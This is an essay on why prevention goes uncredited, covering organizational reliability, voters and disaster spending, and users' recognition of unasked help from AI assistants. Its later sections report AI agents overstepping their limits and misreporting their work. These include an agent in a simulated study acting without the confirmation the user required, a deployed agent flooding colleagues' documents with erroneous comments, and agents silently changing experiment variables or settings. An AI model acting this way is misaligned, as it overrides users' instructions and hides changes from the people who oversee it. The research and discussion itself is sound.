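Besides delay, lack of attention leads organizations to neglect prevention. The organizational theorist Karl Weick described reliability as a "dynamic non-event" in his 1987 article *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *HRO and RE* that "dynamic" refers to the adjustments people keep making to hold a system steady, and "non-event" to the result, which is that no accident happens. The psychologist James Reason (1998) wrote in *Achieving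 a safe culture* that people who see nothing happening assume nothing will happen if they carry on as before, although it takes constant work to keep things that way.

Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick report in *Doing No Harm* that between 2 and 4 percent of American hospital patients fall during their stay. Administrators track infection rates and length of stay, but they don't necessarily record that a patient didn't fall, or that a nurse walked him to the bathroom.

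The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objected that nobody can count non-events. He proposed counting what goes right instead, since a process that fails once in 10,000 times offers 9,999 successes to learn from. Haavik and colleagues think this is largely a play on words, but that it steers researchers toward watching ordinary work. For assigning credit, watching that work matters more than counting successes, because a tally of 9,999 safe landings has the same weakness as a long run of uneventful interventions.

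### Organizations that do reward prevention

The carmaker's own history contradicts one engineer's remark that "nobody ever gets credit." The executive behind the successful manufacturing program was promoted after it. When he began, his staff had traced a sample product through the factory and found that it took 18 days to make, with only 0.5 percent of that time spent on work that added value. Every plant then had to calculate and report such figures. Between 1988 and 1995 the average time fell from about 15 days to less than one, which freed so much floor space that the company no longer needed two of five planned new plants. Much of this was general improvement, not strictly prevention, but it was slow, unglamorous work on the process, and it earned credit because everyone could see the time falling.

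The pumps at Lima had about 500 fewer failures in 1998 than in 1991, so the effect of prevention was also visible there, even though nobody can name the pumps that would have broken under the old regime. This works only where failures are common enough for a drop to stand out.

Airlines have too few crashes for that, so aviation also collects *near misses*. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* defines these as unintended, potentially preventable departures from a goal or standard that cause no harm. The best-known collection is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's confidential program for American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. Hospitals have tried to copy it. Unlike a quiet night, a near miss is a visible event, and a witness can describe how it nearly ended badly. Organizations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents "prize the identification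 of errors and close calls", according to *High-Reliability Health Care*. In his 1987 article, Weick likewise recommended praising reliability inside the organization.

People report their own close calls only if doing so is safe. Reason argues that reporting depends on a *just culture*, in which everyone understands which behavior is acceptable and which is not. He contrasts this with the Soviet nuclear industry before the Chernobyl disaster. The engineer Grigori Medvedev wrote that for 35 years its power stations did not tell one another about their accidents, so nobody could learn from them. The carmaker's engineers did the same on a smaller scale when they kept quiet about design problems for fear of their managers. Vogus and colleagues report that at Virginia Mason Medical Center, by contrast, executives visit the wards to ask about near misses, and any employee can halt a process that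 is likely to harm a patient.

Even so, near-miss reporting gives credit for noticing a close call, and a mechanic whose careful service prevents one has nothing to report. These works also don't compare the careers of people who prevent trouble with those of people who rescue troubled projects. A fairer version of the engineer's remark would be that prevention seldom earns credit unless an organization has a way to count it.

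### What carries over to an AI assistant

None of this research concerns AI assistants, so applying it to them requires inference. A company that judges its assistant by visible activity, such as tasks completed, messages answered and days of use, could make a mistake like one Reason describes in the Royal Navy. In the late nineteenth century, a captain's promotion depended largely on how brightly his ship shone, so crews polished the watertight doors until they were no longer watertight.

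An engineer who adds a feature to the assistant can point to a rise in completed tasks, while one who has it check when certificates expire can point mainly to a higher computing bill. If the company drops the checks, it saves money that day, but the outages come over the following months, scattered among users who will mostly blame their web hosts. Measuring the assistant by users' thanks adds another bias, because users can thank it for ending an outage but not for averting one they never heard about. Training the assistant on user approval could build that bias into its behavior.

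Other parts of the capability trap model fit an AI assistant less well. In a human team, upkeep and output compete for the same 40 hours a week, but an assistant can check a certificate while it updates prices. The main limits on doing both are cost and the user's patience. A trained AI model also doesn't wear out like a pump, although its connections to other companies' software need maintenance. The capability trap therefore describes the people who build the assistant better than it describes the assistant.

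The misattribution should also be easier to avoid with an AI assistant. Factory managers overrated pressure because they couldn't see what their workers had stopped doing, whereas a company can log every check its assistant runs or skips. A company with a million users can also estimate how many outages the checks avert by running a far larger holdout than the owner of a single shop could.

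## Whether the public undervalues prevention or does not hear of it

A company can log every check its assistant runs and still get no credit for the problems those checks prevent. Telling users about these problems might help if they never hear of them otherwise, but it won't help if they already hear of them and don't much care. Political scientists have debated the same question about voters and natural disasters. The US government spends far more on relief after disasters than on preparing for them, and it is not clear that voters prefer this.

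### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. For the three years before each election, they added up federal spending in each county on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result.

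Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain even a fifth as large as the one from relief.

This matters because preparedness seems to save a lot of money. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1 percent cost $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The figure rises to about $15 when later cycles are included, assuming 4 percent interest and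 projects that lose 6 percent of their effect each year.

The $15 is a rough estimate, and the statistical uncertainty in the damage figure alone means it could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project will save less if the government has already built the most urgent ones. But even $3 would be a good return, and the government was spending only about $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

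Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure", but their results allow other explanations. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, while relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, and neither did preparedness spending. Since 99.6 percent of preparedness spending also went to communities, voters may favor checks over public works rather than cure over prevention. A farmer who receives a check is glad of the money and also knows that the government sent it, and election results can't show which of these won the vote.

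Healy and Malhotra tested some explanations. If voters were crediting the wrong president, projects that began and ended within one term should have done better, but they didn't. Large projects, which should be easier to notice, did no better than small ones. But Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the spending. A later article about their work, published on the politics site Good Authority, acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of why voters behave this way and lists unawareness as one possibility.

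One piece of evidence suggests that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percent higher in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed from the rest in other ways.

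### How rational voters could punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a formal model to show that fully rational voters could behave in much the same way. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness* (Hartmann, 2023) sets out the model's main assumptions. Voters see how much a politician spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens, and what relief follows. They don't know how likely the disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. Corrupt politicians profit from prevention spending, so they favor it even when voters don't need it.

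As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 80 of every 100 politicians are honest and 20 are corrupt, and that a region needs a new flood dam 30 percent of the time.

1. At first, honest politicians build a dam only when the region needs one, while corrupt politicians always build. Of the 100, 24 honest and 20 corrupt politicians build dams.
2. A voter who sees a dam should put the chance that its builder is corrupt at 20 in 44, or 45 percent. For an untried challenger the chance is 20 percent. She votes for the challenger, even though the region needed about two-thirds of these dams.
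3. Honest politicians who foresee this, and who care enough about staying in office, stop building dams even when the region needs them. A dam is now even stronger evidence of corruption.
4. Corrupt politicians who want to keep their jobs hold back too. Once nobody builds, the lack of a dam says nothing about who is honest, and voters have no reason to replace anyone.

The voters in step 4 know that they are getting too little prevention. They re-elect the incumbent anyway because a challenger would also provide too little, and they would turn against a politician who did build. Gailmard and Patty find this outcome in their model, where voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates despite being certain that they underspend on prevention.

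So voters may value prevention and know all about the spending, yet still withhold credit because they can't tell whether this particular dam was necessary. Publicity about the dam would not help its builder, because the dam itself makes voters suspicious. Telling voters that dams are generally a good investment probably wouldn't be enough either, a point Hartmann credits to Gailmard and Patty.

### What people say when they know about the spending

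In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the idea that voters don't want prevention. They point out that earlier researchers mostly inferred this from election results or known biases, without measuring how many people supported prevention. Their article, published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, rests mainly on a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, with a follow-up survey of 2,104 in 2023. The samples were weighted to resemble the population but were not random.

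The researchers explained the difference between prevention and relief and warned that more spending might mean higher taxes. When they asked which the government should prioritize, 69 percent of respondents chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. A strong majority chose prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, although support for spending more on it was only close to a majority in such groups.

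People seem to hold these opinions sincerely, rather than just giving polite answers to a leading question. Before mentioning prevention, the researchers asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30 percent brought up prevention and 33 percent brought up relief. The researchers also gave people lists of reasons for each priority. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among those who also read the reasons for relief. Support for putting relief first averaged 0.61 among people who read only the reasons for relief and 0.55 among those who read both lists.

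The researchers tested whether public support for prevention would lead voters to credit a politician for it, using descriptions of a governor running for re-election. Each respondent rated four versions of this governor, who had or had not increased spending on prevention, and had or had not increased spending on relief. When spending went up, the description said the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

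That is the reverse of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections. Gilens and colleagues suggest that information explains the difference. Relief follows an event already in the news, while prevention happens when reporters have little reason to look. Politicians may also fail to publicize prevention because they misjudge their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a national survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's summary of that work, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

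### What information fails to change

If ignorance is the problem, telling people about the benefits of preparedness should increase their support for it. Bechtel and Mannino (2021) tested this in *Ready When the Big One Comes* by asking 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Those who received no extra information gave about $44 million to preparedness on average. Another group, chosen at random, first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and that preparedness costs much less than relief. They gave about $5 million more to preparedness.

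The information therefore had a clear effect, similar for Republicans and Democrats, but people still split the money about evenly. Some may have doubted the figures, and others may have believed them but still wanted to keep plenty of money for victims, since preparation can't stop every disaster. The experiment measured how people would spend a budget, so it can't show whether they would have given a politician more credit.

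Price had a modest effect too. Bechtel and Mannino asked about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Cutting its cost from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from about 6.3 to 6.8 on a ten-point scale. Living through a disaster doesn't seem to teach people to prefer prevention either. Neither respondents' own accounts of past disasters nor official records of damage in their counties predicted how much they would spend on preparedness.

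Researchers disagree about how to read these results. Bechtel and Mannino, who set out to explain opposition to preparedness, stress that the median respondent gave it slightly less than half the money, 48 percent. Gilens and colleagues reply that this is far above what the government spends. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, preparedness received about 6 percent of the combined total. The reply is persuasive on that comparison, because people who would raise the share eightfold can hardly be the reason it is so low.

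Hartmann's experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, suggests that people may value successful prevention but doubt that efforts at prevention will succeed. He asked 810 villagers to make six choices each between two imaginary candidates for parliament. He randomly varied whether a candidate had worked hard on a disaster plan and, separately, whether the plan had limited the flood damage.

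Villagers gave candidates less credit for effort on preparedness than for effort on relief. But when a plan had limited the damage, they rewarded it about as much as a donation to the village after the flood. There was also some sign that people who happened to see more successful plans during the experiment began to give more credit for effort.

Hartmann found no evidence that fear of corruption explained the doubts about preparedness. This is only weak evidence against Gailmard and Patty's model, though, because his descriptions stated whether each candidate had a conviction for corruption. In the model, the problem arises because voters can't know that.

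His results also suggest why the American survey came out so favorably. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which might lead people to assume that the spending works. Bechtel and Mannino asked about "preparing for disasters", which implies less about effectiveness, and got a more even split.

### Weighing the surveys against the votes

The surveys show that prevention can earn credit when people know about it, but they are a poor guide to how much it would earn in an election. A respondent who approves of a governor's tax increase doesn't have to pay it. She also knows almost nothing else about the governor, whereas a real voter has the economy, the parties and many other issues to consider.

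Votes have real consequences, but they reflect both what people want and what they know. Disaster relief also lets voters see how an incumbent performs. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster can affect an election even if nobody blames the incumbent for it, because it changes what voters can learn about the incumbent. Voters who reward well-run relief may be rewarding the competence they have just seen, and they learn much less about an incumbent's competence from a levee that holds.

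Referendums avoid part of this problem, because voters learn about the spending from the ballot itself. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all topics in a similar period. Only 9 of the 11 passed, and one more failure would have lowered the rate to 73 percent, so the difference means little. Legislatures also sometimes hold these votes soon after a disaster. Still, the results are hard to explain if the public doesn't want prevention.

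Both sides cite the same California measure, a 2006 bond issue of about $4 billion for flood control. A poll two weeks before the vote put support at 59.6 percent, excluding the undecided, and the measure passed with 64.3 percent. To Gilens and colleagues, the match suggests that people vote as they tell pollsters they will. Healy and Malhotra think the measure would not have passed without Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before, and they doubt that concern after a disaster lasts. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and other flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, though the two questions were not quite the same.

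Voters can also approve a levee without giving anyone credit for it, since a referendum has no incumbent to reward. The referendums therefore suggest that people value prevention, but they don't show why presidents get no votes for it.

The evidence is fairly strong that most Americans want more prevention than they get. A lack of publicity is a plausible reason that voters don't reward prevention spending, but this is unproven because none of these researchers measured what voters in each county knew about the spending. Researchers could test this by comparing counties that received similar projects but different amounts of news coverage, or by telling a random group of voters about a real project before an election. Experiments that show citizens hidden government work come closer to such a test.

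In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advises politicians that a backlash is unlikely if spending on prevention is not wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of why it is necessary. The first condition is hard to meet with voters like those in Gailmard and Patty's model, who can't see whether the spending is wasteful.

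### What this means for an assistant's user

The shop owner whose assistant renews her certificate might withhold credit for any of these reasons, and each calls for a different report. If she doesn't know about the renewal, a short message is enough. If she doubts it was necessary, she needs evidence about her own case, such as her host's renewal log. A general statement that expired certificates cost small shops a lot of money is closer to the information in Bechtel and Mannino's experiment, and may change her mind only a little.

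She may also wonder whose interests the renewal served. An assistant doesn't profit from building contracts, but the company that sells it may charge by the task or want it to look busy. If so, a report of forty fixes in a month could make a sensible owner more suspicious, much as a dam does in Gailmard and Patty's model. The assistant would then get less credit for reporting more fixes, unless she could check that they were necessary.

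The comparison with voters is imperfect. A voter chooses between candidates once every few years and can punish a politician for a wasteful dam only by voting against everything else that politician has done. The owner judges a single assistant on many small acts. She can revoke its permission to renew certificates while letting it continue to update prices, or ask it to get her approval first. She can also closely check five of its forty fixes, whereas a voter may see one dam and no flood for twenty years.

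The owner also has more reason to check than a voter does. A voter gains little by studying flood defenses because one vote almost never decides an election, but the owner's decision directly affects her shop. If the assistant did avert an outage, she alone benefited, so the benefit was more like the relief checks that voters rewarded than like a levee. She may therefore give credit more readily than voters do once she knows what happened, although none of these studies tested that.

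She is worse off in one respect. A politician's opponents and the local newspaper have good reasons to expose a useless dam, but nobody has a similar reason to look through her shop's server logs.

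## What users notice and credit when an assistant acts unasked

To credit her assistant with preventing an outage, the shop owner has to see that it renewed the certificate and understand what problem that solved. She also has to believe that the certificate would otherwise have expired, and attribute the lack of an outage to the assistant rather than to her web host or luck.

### Four steps to credit

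The figures below are invented. Each percentage applies only to the cases that got past the step before.

| Step | Share that get past it | Left of 100 averted problems |
|---|---|---|
| **The user sees the action** | 60% | 60 |
| **She recognizes the problem it addressed** | 50% | 30 |
| **She believes the problem would have happened** | 50% | 15 |
| **She attributes the result to the assistant** | 80% | 12 |

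The first three steps determine the notice rate, which is 15 percent here. With these figures, if an assistant prevents 100 problems, its owner notices 15 and credits the assistant for 12. In the other three cases, she knows she had a narrow escape but credits someone else, perhaps herself for setting up the assistant.

No single remedy would raise the total much. If the assistant reported every action, the first rate would rise to 100 percent and the total to 20. If it instead supplied evidence that raised the third rate to 90 percent, the total would be about 22. Doing both would bring it to 36, and most of the remaining loss would come from users who read the report without understanding what the action was for. These totals are probably optimistic, because people who learn of an action only from a report may know less about servers than people who would have found it themselves, and so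 may do worse at the later steps.

A higher rate at the third step is also not always better, because an owner who believes that every problem was coming will credit the assistant for needless interventions as well as for the problems it averted.

The second step may be getting harder for people who write software with AI agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, while others wrote the code themselves with a chatbot that gave only high-level help. The agent's users did better on the initial task but understood their code less, and people still preferred the agent. A developer who doesn't understand her own program is less likely to recognize that one changed line kept it from crashing.

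Gratitude may depend on the second step too. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a review of research on help at work, which argued that people feel more grateful for help the more pressing their need was. If so, a user who never learns how close the deadline was would feel less grateful. The same article describes an experiment about a colleague who gives someone a lift after the last bus, but the researchers' attempt to vary the urgency failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether urgency affects gratitude.

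Doubt at the third step is often reasonable. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 bug reports about problems that somebody had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Even the best models proposed undesirable changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then tended to do nothing about bugs that were only partly fixed. An agent's decision to fix something is therefore weak evidence that it was broken, although these agents were answering requests, so the figures don't measure how often unasked actions are needless.

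### Evidence on the notice rate

No study of AI assistants, coding agents or automatic braking appears to have directly measured how often users notice when the system acts unasked. The closest figures come from surveys of drivers.

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash looks imminent. Many cars combine it with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver first. In a Consumer Reports survey described in The Truth About Cars' *Survey Suggests Most Motorists Dig Advanced Driving Aids* (2019), 47 percent of respondents said one or both had helped prevent a crash. According to Consumer Reports' *Most Drivers Like New Advanced Safety Technology, CR Survey Says*, two-thirds of drivers who used blind spot warning had said the same of that system. One Toyota owner wrote that automatic braking "has saved my bacon on the freeway". The first two steps are easy here, because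 the driver feels the car brake and can see the bumper ahead.

These figures measure what drivers believe, and drivers seem to give the systems too much credit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, found that the two systems together cut rear-end crashes by half (*Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*). If so, one crash still happens for every one the systems prevent. If 100 owners had really been spared 47 rear-end crashes, they should also have had about 47 others in the same cars, which is hard to believe. Some drivers may be counting bumps too light to appear in crash statistics. Others probably felt the car brake when they would have stopped in time anyway, and credited it with preventing a crash.

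Drivers can also be unaware of the help their cars provide. Kelly Funkhouser, who manages vehicle technology at Consumer Reports, says it is common for owners never to have experienced automatic braking. The British road safety charity Brake surveyed 2,016 drivers in March 2025 and reported that many did not know about the safety features in their own cars.

Software developers readily give credit when they have already seen the problem. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports interviews with nine Google developers about FlowAgent, which suggests repairs for failing tests without being asked. One developer described going off to do other tasks while the agent "just fixes the test for me!" Another called its repairs of complicated tests one of their "biggest wow moments" with AI agents, but also said it sometimes suggested irrelevant or wrong fixes. The failing test had already shown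 these developers the problem, which was most of what they needed to credit the agent. Developers don't have that evidence when an agent repairs the code before any test fails.

The closest human equivalent of a notice rate comes from couples. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) had partners keep daily diaries of the support they gave and received while one of them faced a major source of stress. Supporters reported many acts of help that the recipients did not. Some supporters may have overrated their own efforts, so the diaries can't give an exact rate. The researchers found that unnoticed support helped recipients cope, and they suggest that knowing about help has an emotional downside. But *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, a diary study of 67 cohabiting couples, found that both noticed and unnoticed support helped when it responded to the recipient's needs.

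### A study that would measure it

An experiment on what users notice would have to create problems that are known to be coming, let the assistant stop some of them, and then ask users what happened. A truck simulator study, *Effects of experience and electronic stability control on low friction collision avoidance* (Markkula, Benderius and colleagues, 2013), came close. It tested stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In one experiment, 24 drivers were traveling along a simulated winter highway when a car overtook them, cut in and braked for no apparent reason. The researchers had secretly made the road slippery without changing how it looked. Half the drivers had stability control switched on without being told.

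Afterward the drivers rated how severe the situation had been. If the researchers had also asked what kept the truck under control, the answers would have given something like a notice rate. But the researchers could not tell how much the system had helped in this surprise event. The system reliably reduced skidding only in later trials, when drivers knew what was coming. To calculate a notice rate, an experimenter first needs hazards that reliably cause harm if nothing stops them.

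Software is a good source of problems for such an experiment. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) draws on code changes from 35 popular open-source projects. Maintainers later found and fixed defects in these changes that the original task hadn't mentioned. Eleven AI models completed an average of 60.7 percent of the tasks but dealt with the unstated defects in only 14.8 percent. The experimenters would therefore have to supply the fixes themselves rather than rely on an agent to make them.

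The study could run as follows.

1. The researchers plant several such defects in a practice project, each of which will crash the program or corrupt data later in the session. They also plant harmless code that looks just as suspicious.
2. For each participant, they randomly choose which of these items the assistant leaves alone, which it changes silently, and which it changes and reports.
3. Participants work on an unrelated task for long enough that the untouched defects do their damage.
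4. The researchers ask what the assistant did without a request, what each action was for, how likely trouble was without it, and who or what deserves the credit. They start with open questions so as not to give away the answers.
5. Participants decide whether the assistant may keep making such changes.

The untouched defects would show how often participants find and fix such problems themselves, and so how often a fix by the assistant would have averted nothing. The harmless code would reveal participants who credit every change. If participants said that 40 percent of the real fixes and 30 percent of the harmless changes had prevented trouble, they would mostly be guessing.

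If users noticed about 15 percent of silent fixes, a sample of about 200 fixes would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. The researchers would need more if each participant saw several, because one person's answers tend to be similar. They should also repeat the questions a week or two later, since users sometimes discover silent changes long after the work is done. Participants who expect questions about an assistant will probably still watch it more closely than they would at home, so the result would be an upper estimate.

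### What coworkers noticed about Team Agent

Until somebody runs such a study, the best evidence about real users comes from interviews. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied Team Agent, an AI agent that joined the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It could schedule meetings, file bug reports and comment on people's work without being asked, and it gave more than 11,000 responses over five months. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including some who liked the agent and some who did not. Some of the paper's authors built Team Agent, but other researchers conducted the interviews and did not share the raw data with them.

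Users appreciated some of the agent's initiative. One was glad that it had messaged them directly about work that was drifting from the team's plan, which is probably the paper's closest example of an averted problem. Another said it had found a bug in a way no human would have tried. A third thought it had behaved well when it asked two people who were monopolizing a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. In each case, the agent had pointed out a problem that people could then see for themselves.

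The interview method favors such cases. The researchers asked each participant to recall a time when Team Agent had helped and a time when it had done harm. Nobody can recall a missed deadline that the agent prevented without their knowledge, so the interviews can't measure how often that happened.

Its mistakes were easy to recall. One morning, developers found that the agent had left a string of comments on their documents about contradictions that were only differences between older and newer versions. A participant who had also called the agent a "lifesaver" said the comments "stole time away from a lot of developers". The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs and turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.

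Users had trouble working out when to rely on the agent. One, who called it a "black box", told it to respond less often. It agreed, but the user had no idea where it had recorded the instruction. Another reported having to watch everything it did, and said it did some things very well and others very badly, a combination rarely found in one human colleague. This uncertainty matters most at the third step to credit, because a user who can't predict when the agent is right has little basis for judging whether the problem it claims to have caught was real.

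Some users responded by moving conversations to places the agent couldn't read. One described side chats without the agent for sensitive subjects such as hiring, and another had created an agent-free space to keep a sense of autonomy. A third suspected that the team was using its shared chat less. A team that moves its conversations loses some protection, because the agent can't catch a scheduling mistake in a chat it can't read. The team is unlikely to notice this loss, for the same reasons it didn't notice the protection.

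One participant described a "bystander effect". When somebody asked for help in a group chat and the agent reacted to the message, teammates assumed that someone was dealing with it and stayed silent, although the agent was doing nothing useful. Frequent visible activity can therefore make a team less safe if its members take it as a sign that they needn't step in.

### When the result is right and trust still falls

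Even experienced developers can disagree about the same kind of initiative. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with a coding agent, one participant was pleased that the agent "anticipated what I wanted to do". Another had to reject its work and write a new prompt telling it to make only the change requested.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the quality of an agent's work from how far the agent goes without approval, which the paper calls *intervention depth*. An agent can prepare something privately, suggest it, or carry it out. The researchers built Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment for testing agents over several days, and adapted scenarios from it for a study with 30 people.

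Participants read records of four simulated weeks and imagined being the user. In one, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session or reminder. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a sensible session in a free slot and reports it only afterward. The results were correct in all four weeks, and only how far the agent intervened varied. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

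Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent ignored a user's preference it had previously respected, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent began respecting a preference it had previously ignored. In the weeks when the agent respected the preference, ignored it and then respected it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated that last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, so they thought the agent had behaved well but still trusted it less than at the start. One wrote that there was probably no major harm, but "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

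This resembles the shop owner's case, where one visible failure outweighs dozens of uneventful interventions. Here nothing had failed, but participants treated the breach of permission itself as a failure. That is sensible, since an agent that ignores a clear instruction about a calendar might also ignore one about a bank account. But the study therefore mostly measures how much trust users lose when an agent acts against their instructions. The shop owner has never mentioned certificates, so she hasn't forbidden anything, and her trust might fall less or not at all.

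Agents also lost trust by asking too often. One participant gave up on an agent that kept seeking approval after the user had told it not to. But participants penalized overstepping more. They sometimes had to choose between complete work from an agent that took too much or too little autonomy and slightly incomplete work from one that took the right amount. They chose the incomplete work in 68.3 percent of comparisons when the user had demanded approval, but in only 15 percent when the user had told the agent to go ahead by itself.

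Timing strongly affected whether participants would accept help. They would accept correct help in only 26.7 percent of cases when it competed with what the user was doing, but would accept overnight help in 97.8 percent of cases, even though it needed corrections in the morning. A certificate renewal at midnight would also be well timed.

The sample was small and mostly students, and participants judged written records rather than using an agent over time. Still, the results should worry companies that use AI models to grade their assistants. The AI judges' trust scores tended to track the quality of the work more than intervention depth. The judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable, although it matched the user's preferred depth only 52.4 percent of the time.

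An assistant that doesn't report its changes also risks being suspected of sabotage. In late November 2026, several people claimed online that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, calls the idea "unsubstantiated". The evidence he had seen consisted of screenshots and hearsay, and nobody had released full records or a repeatable experiment.

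Breunig thinks the suspicion goes back to the launch of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic said it would limit the model's help with some AI development work in ways users would not see. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. For Fable 5.2, the model people were complaining about, the company said it had limited certain research skills during training but did not alter the related skills while people were using the model. Breunig writes that the trust was already gone by then.

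His own explanation is that agents make more choices during a task than any user could review. A choice looks like initiative if the user later agrees with it, and like "ineptitude at best, sabotage at worst" if not. While he was running some unusual experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him, and he had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. He has had similar trouble with GPT and GLM, models from other companies, which suggests a general tendency of these systems rather than a plot by one developer.

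The same thing could happen to a repair that did prevent a problem. Suppose the assistant silently raises a limit in the shop's server settings and so prevents a crash during a sale. The owner is unlikely to read those settings until something else breaks. When she does, she will find a change she didn't make. Because she doesn't know about the crash it prevented, she may blame the change for the new problem. Asking the assistant about it may not help, because, as Breunig notes, a model will almost always apologize to an annoyed user, even for a good decision.

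### Unasked help earns less thanks

People may give less credit for help they didn't ask for, even when they see it and know who gave it. The best-known evidence comes from a paper on human coworkers, *The Benefits of Receiving Gratitude for Helpers* (Lee, Bradburn and colleagues, 2019), which compared help that a colleague had requested with help that a worker volunteered. In the first of its two studies, 54 full-time employees reported over 10 days on the help they had given and the gratitude they had received, producing 232 daily observations (Michigan State University, 2018). They were more likely to receive gratitude when their help had been requested. Employees who received gratitude also felt more engaged in their work the next day.

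Russell Johnson, one of the researchers, went further than the evidence when he told the university that people should "just sit back" and wait for a request. He told the NZ Herald about follow-up surveys of about 500 employees, in which people who had volunteered help said they had understood the problem less clearly. People who had received unrequested help felt more threatened by it and said it was less effective. Some of the missing gratitude may therefore be a fair response to worse help. An assistant that reads a certificate's expiry date correctly doesn't have that particular problem, but one that guesses what a user wants from a chat message may.

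By contrast, *Feeling obliged or happy to be a good soldier?* (Zhan, Long and colleagues, 2021) found that unrequested help put people in a better mood, while requested help made them feel obliged. Both kinds of help led people to do more for their employer. The findings come from a scenario experiment with 231 people and a diary study in which 111 people made 854 daily entries.

The two findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues' diaries recorded the gratitude that helpers received, while Zhan and colleagues studied how the people being helped felt. Someone can be pleased by a favor without telling the person who did it. A company that judged its assistant by users' thanks would therefore also miss users who were pleased and kept using the product but never said so.

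Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, extended the question to AI. They asked American workers to imagine receiving help while preparing a client presentation. Participants then rated *self-threat*, the feeling that the help casts doubt on their own ability, with items such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They also said how willing they would be to accept the help and use the helper again.

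In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 761 participants to one of four versions. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor, and either the participant asked for help or the helper offered it.

| | Requested help | Unasked help |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-threat, AI helper** | 2.37 | 2.70 |
| **Self-threat, human helper** | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| **Willingness to accept, AI helper** | 5.43 | 4.91 |
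| **Willingness to accept, human helper** | 6.24 | 5.46 |

People rated unasked help from the AI as more threatening than requested help, but the difference was small, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. For the human helper, the difference was three times as large. AI help was already somewhat threatening when people had asked for it, so offering it unasked increased the threat less.

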